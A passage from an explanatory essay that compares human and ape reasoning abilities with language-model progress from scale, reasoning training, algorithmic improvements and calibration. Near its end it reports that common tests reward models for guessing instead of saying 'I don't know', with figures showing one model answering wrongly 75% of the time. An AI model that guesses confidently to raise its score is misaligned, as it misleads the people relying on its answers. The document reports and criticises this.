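Evans and Stanovich think cognitive decoupling is what makes human thought unique. They argue that other animals have some control over their behaviour but are much worse at imagining the consequences of an action before taking it.

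Redshaw and Suddendorf (2016) tested a simple form of this by dropping a reward into a forked tube with two exits. Most four-year-olds held a hand under each exit, while apes and two-year-olds usually covered only one. But in an experiment by Engelmann and colleagues (2023), chimpanzees protecting two pieces of food from a person were more likely to guard both when they couldn't tell which one the person would try to take. Apes may therefore be able to prepare for two possible outcomes, at least when competing for food. Neither experiment required a chain of suppositions like the ones people use in a proof or a plan.

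### Relations between relations

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) propose a different adaptation in *Darwin's mistake*. They argue that many animals can learn relations they perceive, such as "bigger than", but only people reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the pairs look nothing alike. Penn and colleagues think that language and culture alone can't explain this difference between people and other animals, and that evolution added a new system of representation to the one people inherited from their ancestors.

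The main opposing evidence is the pair-matching test that chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" passed, in which an animal that sees AA has to choose BB over CD. Three orangutans and a gorilla with no symbol training have passed it too. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed by judging how varied each display is. A standard measure of variety is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

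Here p is the share of the display that each kind of item makes up. Entropy is 0 bits for a display of identical items, 4 bits for 16 different items, and 1 bit for two different items. An animal that relies on variety should therefore have trouble recognising "different" in a display of two. Two baboons that had learned the task with 16 items fell to chance on "different" trials when the sample display shrank to two, but did as well as before on "same" trials. Two people who took the same test were hardly affected.

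A chimpanzee named Sarah, who had learned to communicate with plastic symbols, came closer to a real analogy when she judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. But later tests with shapes showed that she was counting how many features changed and ignoring which ones. Nobody has repeated the test with everyday objects, so her success is weak evidence.

Hooded crows have also done well. Lazareva and colleagues (2004) trained eight crows to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, then tested them on B and D. The birds had extra practice at choosing D over E, so simple reward learning should have made them prefer D. Crows that had seen circles shrink from A to E on the backs of the cards chose B instead. Penn and colleagues accept that reward learning can't explain this, but suggest that the birds pictured the items in a row without understanding the logic of ordering.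 Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two crows to match identical pictures. The crows then matched pairs by their relation, AA with BB, without further training.

The strongest evidence of rule learning in monkeys that Penn and colleagues discussed was a 2002 study reporting that tamarins noticed when a series of syllables broke a pattern such as AAB. The journal later retracted the study after an investigation at Harvard found that the data didn't support the result.

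Wasserman (2008) argues in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that Penn and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss what animals can do. Almost any success on a nonverbal test has some perceptual explanation, so experiments need to make the perceptual shortcut give the wrong answer, as the later tests of Sarah did. No animal has clearly passed such a test so far.

Christie and Gentner (2014) found that children under four failed the same pairs test, which requires matching AA with BB, but three-year-olds could pass it after experience with words for the relation. In an earlier commentary, Gentner and Christie (2008) argued that people have an inborn capacity for relations and that language strengthens it. A word or token can make a hard comparison easy. If AA and BB both go with the token for "same", the learner only has to notice that the tokens match. This favours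 a learned method, though it may need an inherited ability to build on.

### How attention control supports reasoning

Solving the bat-and-ball problem takes working memory to hold the equation and attention control to suppress the intuitive answer of 10 cents. Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.72 between working memory and reasoning with new problems, so each accounts for about half the variation in the other. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, cite research suggesting that the two are linked because both need attention control.

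That would favour a control system over storage capacity, but the evidence is mixed. Rey-Mermet and colleagues (2019) found that common tests of attention control had too little in common to form a single measure, so it is hard to say that one ability explains the link. Correlations among people also can't show how the ability evolved, because these studies compare only humans.

Brain injuries provide more direct evidence for a dedicated system. Waltz and colleagues (1999) found that patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could solve problems that involved one relation but failed when they had to combine two. Patients with damage to the temporal lobe, matched for IQ, could combine relations but were worse at remembering facts and events. Combining relations therefore seems to depend on particular brain tissue, though that tissue might still be an enlarged version of something apes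 have.

### One control system or several?

If humans have a specially evolved system for controlling attention, attention control might be organised differently in chimpanzees. The most widely accepted model of control in human adults has one general factor that affects every control task and two narrower factors, one for switching between tasks and one for updating working memory.

In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, Völter, Reindl and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern with nine nonverbal tasks. Three tested inhibition, such as choosing an opaque box over a transparent one when the subject could see the food in the transparent box but not reach it. Three tested switching attention, and three tested memory for hidden rewards during a distraction. The study included 185 children, mostly aged three to five, and 55 chimpanzees.

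Correlations between the tasks were low to moderate in both children and chimpanzees, and tasks meant to measure the same ability did not reliably correlate with one another. The best single factor explained only 16% of the variation in children and 19% in chimpanzees, and it was unclear from the data whether one, two or three factors fitted best. The samples were small for this kind of analysis. The clearer structure in adults could also be partly due to similarities between the tests, many of which use letters and numbers.

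Larger studies of children haven't found a simple pattern either. Howard, Okely and Ellis (2015), in *Evaluation of a differentiation model of preschoolers’ executive functions*, tested 281 preschoolers and found that control abilities didn't steadily separate with age and might even merge for a time. Kuhn, Camerota and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Three Executive Function Batteries in a Preschool-Aged Sample*, studied 846 children and found that scores on three sets of cognitive tests correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51.

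These results don't favour either view, because a dedicated control system and a larger general capacity would both make scores on different tasks rise together. Comparisons between species are also inconsistent. Some studies have found that young children control their attention better than apes, but Wobber's comparison of two- to four-year-olds found no difference on tests of attention and motivation.

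### Is a chimpanzee's working memory too small for recursion?

Recursion means applying an operation to its own result, as in "the friend of the friend of my sister". Read (2008), in *Working Memory*, argued that chimpanzees can't think recursively because they can keep only two or three things in mind. Read, Manrique and Walker later put the chimpanzee limit at 2 ± 1 items, compared with the traditional human figure of 7 ± 2. If they are right, chimpanzees seem to lack recursion because their working memory is smaller.

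Their main evidence from the wild is nut cracking at Bossou in Guinea. A chimpanzee has to put a nut on a stone anvil and hit it with another stone. About a quarter never learn, despite seeing others do it every day. Some put the nut on the anvil and hit it with a fist, while others leave it on the ground and hit it with a stone. Read and colleagues think these animals can hold two objects in mind but not three. At Taï in Ivory Coast, where chimpanzees use exposed tree roots as anvils, all of them learn. Read and colleagues suggest that a fixed root doesn't take up space in working memory.

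The philosopher Peter Carruthers instead blamed the failures on a poor understanding of physical forces. Read and colleagues reply that this doesn't explain why every chimpanzee at Taï succeeds. But the Bossou animals may have missed the age at which chimpanzees learn the skill most easily. Some chimpanzees also use as many as five tools to reach one goal, so they can manage some long sequences, perhaps because each step reminds them of the next.

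Read and colleagues also estimate the limit by comparing chimpanzees with children. Diamond and Doar (1989) had tested infants every month from 7 to 12 months of age and found that the delay over which they could remember something grew steadily. Read extended that line so that it reaches seven items at age 12. For a child aged m months, that gives

items = 7 × (0.16m − 1.01) / 22.03

or 2.1 items at age four and 2.7 at age five. In one test, the only way to get a peanut out of a narrow tube was to add water until it floated up. Chimpanzees did about as well as children between four and five would, so Read and colleagues give them the same number of items. This assumes that equal success requires equal working memory, and they accept that the task doesn't test working memory directly.

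The argument about recursion has a bigger problem. Four-year-olds use recursive sentences like "I think Daddy said we're going". If their working memory holds only about two items, a limit of two can't be what stops chimpanzees from doing the same. Children would need something else that chimpanzees lack, such as an adaptation for language.

Another test shows how hard it is to turn a score into a number of items. In a 2019 experiment, chimpanzees had to empty up to six boxes of food without reopening one, while the experimenter shuffled the boxes between choices. Völter's group reported that the best chimpanzee opened 5.67 boxes on average before making a mistake, compared with 4.0 for seven-year-old children. Read and colleagues object that this compares the best chimpanzee with average children. Excluding that animal, they estimated that the others would average 3.36 with six boxes.

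Choosing at random would give an average of 2.8, and remembering only the last two boxes would give 4.2. By this calculation, seven-year-olds remember fewer than two boxes, yet by Read and colleagues' own formula they can hold about four items in memory. The children must have failed for reasons other than limited memory capacity, and the chimpanzees may have too.

Comparing two items with seven also exaggerates the gap. Read and colleagues cite the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate that people can attend to only about four items at once and reach seven by using strategies such as grouping. If so, people may have about twice the capacity of chimpanzees, plus better methods for using it.

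Coolidge and Wynn (2005), in *Working Memory, its Executive Functions, and the Emergence of Modern Thinking*, suggest that a mutation 60,000 to 130,000 years ago improved either working memory in general or the memory for speech sounds. The first would be a gain in capacity and the second a more specific adaptation. But nobody has identified such a mutation, and genetic studies suggest that some living human populations began to separate more than 200,000 years ago, so it would have had to spread between them afterwards.

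### Can practice enlarge working memory?

If reasoning depends on the size of working memory, training that enlarges it should improve reasoning. Jaeggi and colleagues (2008) reported such a gain after people practised tracking two streams of items at once. Redick and colleagues (2013) ran a stricter test in which the comparison group trained on a visual search task. After 20 sessions, people were much better at the task they practised but no better at reasoning. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined 87 publications and found no convincing benefit for reasoning when comparison groups also received some kind of training.

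The training probably didn't increase capacity, in which case this isn't evidence against the capacity view. In a 1980 study, a student practised remembering digits for over 230 hours and raised his span from 7 to 79 by treating groups of digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about 6 because the method worked only for digits.

The training studies show that practice on one task doesn't easily enlarge working memory, and that the tricks people learn in training don't carry over to reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that people reason well just because they have had more practice at holding things in mind. But the studies can't show what would happen if someone's working memory capacity doubled.

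### What schooling and notation add

In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria gave logic problems to farmers in Central Asia. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who had never been to school replied that they hadn't been there and couldn't say, while people with even a little schooling usually answered "white".

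Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) found that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned better from unfamiliar premises when told that the events took place on another planet. They could already separate a supposition from what they knew, but needed a sign that the situation called for it. Schooling therefore seems to teach people when to reason from a supposition, although Luria's results might suggest that it creates the ability. Learning to write isn't enough by itself. Scribner and Cole (1981) studied the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school, and found that knowing the script did little for performance on logic problems, while schooling helped.

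Notation helps in another way, by storing intermediate results outside the head. Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which several variables affected one another. Accuracy fell between three variables and four, and with five people did no better than chance. Yet engineers work with equations that have dozens of variables, because they can write them down and deal with a few at a time. (AI developers now train language models to write out intermediate steps too.)

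Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, asks whether the difference between human and animal minds could come from such external symbol systems. Experiments by Sarah Boysen and colleagues in the 1990s suggest that symbols can help even a chimpanzee with self-control. A chimpanzee chose between two dishes of sweets. The experimenter gave the chosen dish to another chimpanzee, and the one that chose got the other dish. Chimpanzees would have got more sweets by choosing the smaller amount, but they kept pointing to the larger one. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals the chimpanzees already knew, they chose the smaller number. They had understood the rule but couldn't hold back while looking at food. The numerals solved that problem without any increase in brain size, though people had to invent the numerals and teach them to the chimpanzees.

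## How much of AI progress has come from scale?

Researchers can separate the effects of scale and adaptation more easily in language models than in brains, because they can train two models that differ only in size, or give one model a new kind of training and see what it gains. But the companies with the largest models usually change size and method together, and they publish few details. The evidence therefore combines controlled experiments on small models with estimates about large ones.

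### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the best-known historical case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that these programs then lost to simpler ones that used more computation. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

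Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as strong as one with ten times the computing power, and the cost of computing halves every two years. A rival without that knowledge will reach the same strength in under seven years. But the expert program would stay ahead if it could use the cheaper computing equally well, so the argument also depends on Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program and keep it from doing so.

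Sutton had noted that modern vision networks still had a little built-in structure, such as convolution, which makes a network search every part of an image for the same features. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) soon tested a network without most of this structure. They used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their network did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million, so more data made up for the missing structure.

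Sutton's lesson recommends methods that keep improving with more computation, and he named search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit. A new way of learning can therefore fit the lesson and still be an adaptation. Sutton doubts that language models follow the lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

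### The scaling hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, applied a similar view to general AI. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do that.

Branwen distinguished two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once developers have an architecture that scales, they can simply keep enlarging it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on varied data. Branwen compared this to human brains, which look much like scaled-up primate brains. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, researchers have to find the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scale can help. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026)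 also doubts that enlarging a single model is enough. It calculates that a system of specialised agents would learn far more efficiently, but assumes that something already sends each task to the right specialist.

Branwen's argument for the strong version was that a model could predict text as well as people do only by learning about causes, logic and people's motives, since nothing easier would be left to learn. Guessing characters at random takes 8 bits per character, while people reach about 0.7. Knowing how common each letter is brings the figure down to about 5 bits, and knowing the vocabulary brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. After that the gains look tiny. For example, always choosing the right pronoun for a named person saves less than 0.02 bits per character, because the choice comes up so rarely.

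This shows what a nearly perfect predictor would have learned, but not whether any real model will become one. Branwen raised the same doubt. A model might need more text than exists, or use its extra capacity to memorise facts.

Larger models kept improving, though Hoffmann's scaling law later showed that developers had been adding parameters too quickly relative to data. An essay written after GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, predicted that bigger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities. GPT-4 is evidence against that. According to OpenAI's technical report, it solved 92% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI included some of that test's practice problems in GPT-4's training data.

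### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Branwen also claimed that a problem no small network can solve may suddenly become easy for a much larger one. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar problems until they had about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Prompting a model to reason step by step helped only once the model had roughly 100 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, tripling a brain's size might also produce new ones, as Cantlon and Piantadosi propose.

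Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives no credit unless all ten are right. The expected score is p^10:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
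|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model that improves steadily on single tokens will look as though it learned the whole task at once. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

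But some real tasks don't give partial credit either. Someone who carries out nine of the ten steps for making a root safe to eat may still be poisoned. For tasks like this, gradual improvement at each step produces a sudden and important change in what a learner can achieve.

Some jumps in ability also remain when the measure changes. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models did no better than guessing on several tests until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when a finer measure gave credit for being nearly right. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that, early in training, small networks with two or more layers form circuits that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. At about the same time, the networks become much better at using the earlier part of a text. Networks with one layer never make this change. This is good evidence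 that more of the same parts can produce a new kind of processing, but the change appears in networks far smaller than any useful model, so it doesn't tell us whether the same thing happens between an ape brain and a human one.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about prediction. OpenAI used models with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training small models directly on a task can reveal when larger models will start to succeed without such training, but only for models with up to about four times the compute. A sudden jump on a test therefore doesn't prove that something discontinuous happened in the model, and researchers may not predict the jump even when the loss curve is smooth.

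### How reasoning training works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that people wrote. In reasoning training, it writes its own solutions and a program rewards the ones that reach the right answer. A typical round goes like this:

1. The developer gives a pretrained model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several solutions, say 16, with their intermediate steps. The solutions differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
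3. The program gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It doesn't judge the steps.
4. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model R1, the program compares each solution with the others by calculating A = (r − m) / s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
5. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive A slightly more likely and those in solutions with a negative A slightly less likely. A cap on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

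If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

A model can learn to check its work or try a second approach without the developer showing it how. Solutions that do these things are right more often, so reward training makes them more common. DeepSeek (2025) tested this by applying reward training to a model that had received only pretraining. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its solutions became much longer. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, improved with more reward training and with more time to think before answering.

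### What the capability scores show

To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A score means little on its own, but differences between scores show how models compare. The table uses scores and compute estimates that Epoch AI published in 2026:

| Comparison | Change in score | Time between releases | Change in training compute |
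|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | +3.0 | 14 months | No estimate |
| GPT-4o to o1 | +14.0 | 7 months | No estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | +6.7 | Under 1 month | 1.06 times |
| Llama 3.1-8B to Llama 3.1-405B | +13.9 | Same day | 32 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | +11.8 | 23 months | 18 times |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | +12.4 | 5 months | About one-sixth |

OpenAI's score rose by about 0.2 points a month from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 2 points a month from GPT-4o to o1, more than nine times as fast. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is as large as the gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, which Meta built in much the same way but with 32 times as much compute for the largest. So if reasoning training caused the gain, it raised OpenAI's score as much as a very large increase in scale raised Meta's.

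We can't be sure how much of o1's gain over GPT-4o came from scale. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which pretrained model o1 started from, how much compute its reward training took or what else changed. o1 also writes far more before it answers, so part of its lead comes from extra compute during the test. The smaller gain, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, is uncertain too. The ranges that Epoch gives for those two models overlap almost completely, and the gain depends on which version of GPT-4 is used. It is 3 points from the March 2023 version but 7 from the June version, which scored four points lower. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is unlikely to be noise, because their ranges don't overlap.

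DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built R1 on the same pretrained model as V3 and has described how. R1 scored 6.7 points higher than V3 with about 6% more training compute. But V3 had also received some training after pretraining, and R1 takes longer to answer. An updated V3 from March 2025, which used lessons from R1 but gave shorter answers, closed about 60% of the gap, which suggests that much of the benefit came from training and not just from longer answers.

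### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the largest test of the older approach. Epoch estimates that it used about 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and it didn't have o1's reasoning training. It was better than GPT-4, but an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI considered it a disaster at coding because a smaller Anthropic model did better.

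GPT-4.5 improved at least as much as the scaling trend predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the trend. Epoch's figures give a similar result. Across the three Llama 3.1 models, scores rise about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, GPT-4.5 would gain nearly 12 points, and it gained 11.8. Between the two largest Llama models, the rate is only about 5 points, which predicts a gain of 7. If the lower rate is right, some of the improvement must have come from two years of better methods.

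According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was likely the first main GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. Reasoning methods made later training much more valuable, and Epoch estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, and matches the performance that previously took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

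The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative. Still, Epoch AI found large benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4 used about 67 times more compute than GPT-3, while GPT-5 probably used only about three times more than GPT-4.

Epoch thinks OpenAI used a smaller model because the new reasoning training was hard to run on a large one, competitors were close behind, and there wasn't enough time or suitable data. It doesn't conclude that scale had stopped mattering. It expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training couldn't keep producing gains for little compute once it was using a large share of the budget.

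### Had the model already learned to reason?

A better score after reasoning training might mean that the model gained an ability, or that it now uses more reliably one it gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

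pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 11% | 96% |
| After reasoning training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

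Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion with the same models after reasoning training. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions solved more problems in all six sets of maths problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. Two other trained models were almost 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 with one attempt but fell behind with more.

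With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a problem 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model had reached the right answer to 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had at least one properly reasoned solution. On AIME 2024 they could judge only six such problems, and five had a sound solution. They found the same pattern in coding, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

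Shao and colleagues (2025) found even stronger evidence that training brings out abilities a model already has. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a maths test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about maths, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do, such as working through problems by writing code. Random rewards did little for Llama models. Results from Qwen models, which Yue's group mostly used, may therefore exaggerate how much this kind of training brings out existing abilities rather than adding new ones.

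Other studies have found gains that Yue's group didn't. Wen and colleagues (2025) had a language model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the model it was trained from on AIME problems for up to 1,024 attempts. Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer (over 2,000 steps) on maths, coding, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. In maths, where the original was already strong, training sometimes narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

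These results differ because of how rewards work. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct solution, so the model almost never learns from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard reasoning training therefore gives the model no successful solutions to learn from on the problems that most require new ways of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order, can take a model past its original limit. Sun and colleagues (2025) had already done something similar with coding puzzles that the original model couldn't solve, first giving partial credit and then requiring complete solutions. After a long period with almost no full successes, the model quickly became nearly perfect.

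Experiments that also control pretraining support a middle position, in which reward training can create new abilities but builds them from what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reward training expanded what a model could solve only when the problems were slightly beyond its current ability. It helped the model apply its skills in a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that setting.

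### Is reasoning training an adaptation or another form of scale?

Making a model more reliable can be important even when it could already solve a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The 20-step argument described earlier succeeded 82% of the time when each step was 99% reliable. At 70% per step, it would succeed only about once in 1,250 attempts. Training that raises reliability from 70% to 99% per step adds no new kind of step, but it lets a user without an answer key rely on the model. Before training, that user couldn't have picked out the one good solution among more than a thousand bad ones.

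Reasoning training counts as an adaptation, though, only if it adds something that more pretraining would not. More pretraining does improve reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o solved 9% of AIME 2024 problems and GPT-4.5 solved 37%, both without o1's kind of training. o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. We don't know whether a vastly larger GPT-4.5 would also reach 87%, because no developer will pay to train one when reasoning training is cheaper.

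One reason to expect pretraining alone to eventually fall short is that it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. A checker can reward right answers even if nobody has written them down. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, became stronger than any human player without studying human games, by playing against itself and learning from who won. But Go's rules determine exactly who won, and much of what people do has no such checker.

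The method also depended on scale. Zelikman and colleagues (2022) had used a simpler version with a 6-billion-parameter model, training it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. It solved only 10.7% of a set of school maths problems. DeepSeek's pretrained model was far larger and better, and learned to solve most of the problems in a competition for strong students. The training methods also differed, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. In another DeepSeek experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model had trouble discovering good reasoning but could use it once shown. It scored 47% on AIME 2024 after its own reward training, but 73% when it instead learned from R1's written solutions.

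Reasoning training looks like an adaptation that gave developers a second way to use scale. It changed how models learn, and more of the old training had not produced the same results at any scale developers tried. With the new method, more reward training and more thinking time improved results, much as more pretraining had. There is no well-defined way to divide the gain between the method and scale, because the method does little for weak models and strong models did less without it.

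### How much came from better methods?

Progress in pretraining also came partly from better methods. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. But they attributed 60% to 95% of the overall improvement to greater compute, because developers had increased it so quickly.

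More recent models show how much methods can matter when compute stays nearly constant. In Epoch's table, Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, scores 17.8 points higher than Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, with a fifth as many parameters and only about 15% more training compute. But Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text written by larger models, and the estimate for Phi-4 leaves out the compute used to produce those models. Some of the apparent gain from better methods therefore came from the larger models' scale.

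The benefit of a better method can also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of the main innovations on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other published results added less than another factor of ten. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, and the benefit of that change grew with compute.

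A design can save a larger factor of compute at larger scales if it changes the exponent in a scaling law. Suppose error falls as C^−0.05 with the old design and as C^−0.06 with the new one, where C is compute as a multiple of the amount at which the two perform equally well. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. That factor is about 4 when C is a thousand and about 16 when C is a million. A researcher who tested the new design only on a small model might reasonably have thought the improvement too small to pursue.

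This counts against a remark in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that older networks "probably would've worked" and that transformers mainly save compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that saving grows so large that language models like today's might have been too expensive to train without transformers. But their estimate for the largest models extrapolates from smaller experiments, and it accounts for a gain of only about 7,000-fold out of the full 22,000-fold.

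Brains might have changed in the same way. A new wiring pattern could be nearly useless in a small brain but very valuable in a large one, in which case natural selection would favour it only after brains had grown. Human and chimpanzee brains would then differ in both size and wiring, and neither difference would explain much without the other.

Finding better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. It estimates that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. But GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

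## Do metacognition, attention control and social learning appear in AI as it scales?

The benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index mostly test knowledge, maths and coding, so a rising score doesn't show whether a model can notice its own mistakes, ignore a distraction or learn from another agent. People have proposed these abilities as special human adaptations.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for testing such abilities. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. Problem solving and social cognition each combine several of these and bring the total to ten. The plan has three stages:

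1. Testers give an AI system many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers, and an outside body should check them.
2. A representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what share of those people the system beats.

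Burnell and colleagues report the ten results separately because an average can hide a serious weakness. A system that beats 99% of people on eight faculties and 20% on the other two averages 83%, the same as a system that beats 83% of people on all ten. They expect a system with a marked weakness in even one faculty to fail at some things most people can do.

They also say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These faculties matter most here, so the evidence has to come from separate experiments, few of which tested people on the same tasks. Even a complete profile wouldn't show where an ability came from, because they designed the framework to measure what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. To find the source, we need to compare models that differ only in size, only in training or only in the software around them.

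### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which makes its confidence easy to measure. The model is well calibrated if answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions and better at judging whether their own answers were true.

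Pretraining encourages one part of metacognition, matching confidence to accuracy, because it heavily penalizes a model for putting a high probability on the wrong word. This ability seems to have come with scale, and later training can damage it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy on exam questions grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after the training that turned it into an assistant.

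A model can also have useful information about its own uncertainty and not act on it. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses gets a higher score than one that admits ignorance. OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its smaller reasoning models on a set of short factual questions:

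| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

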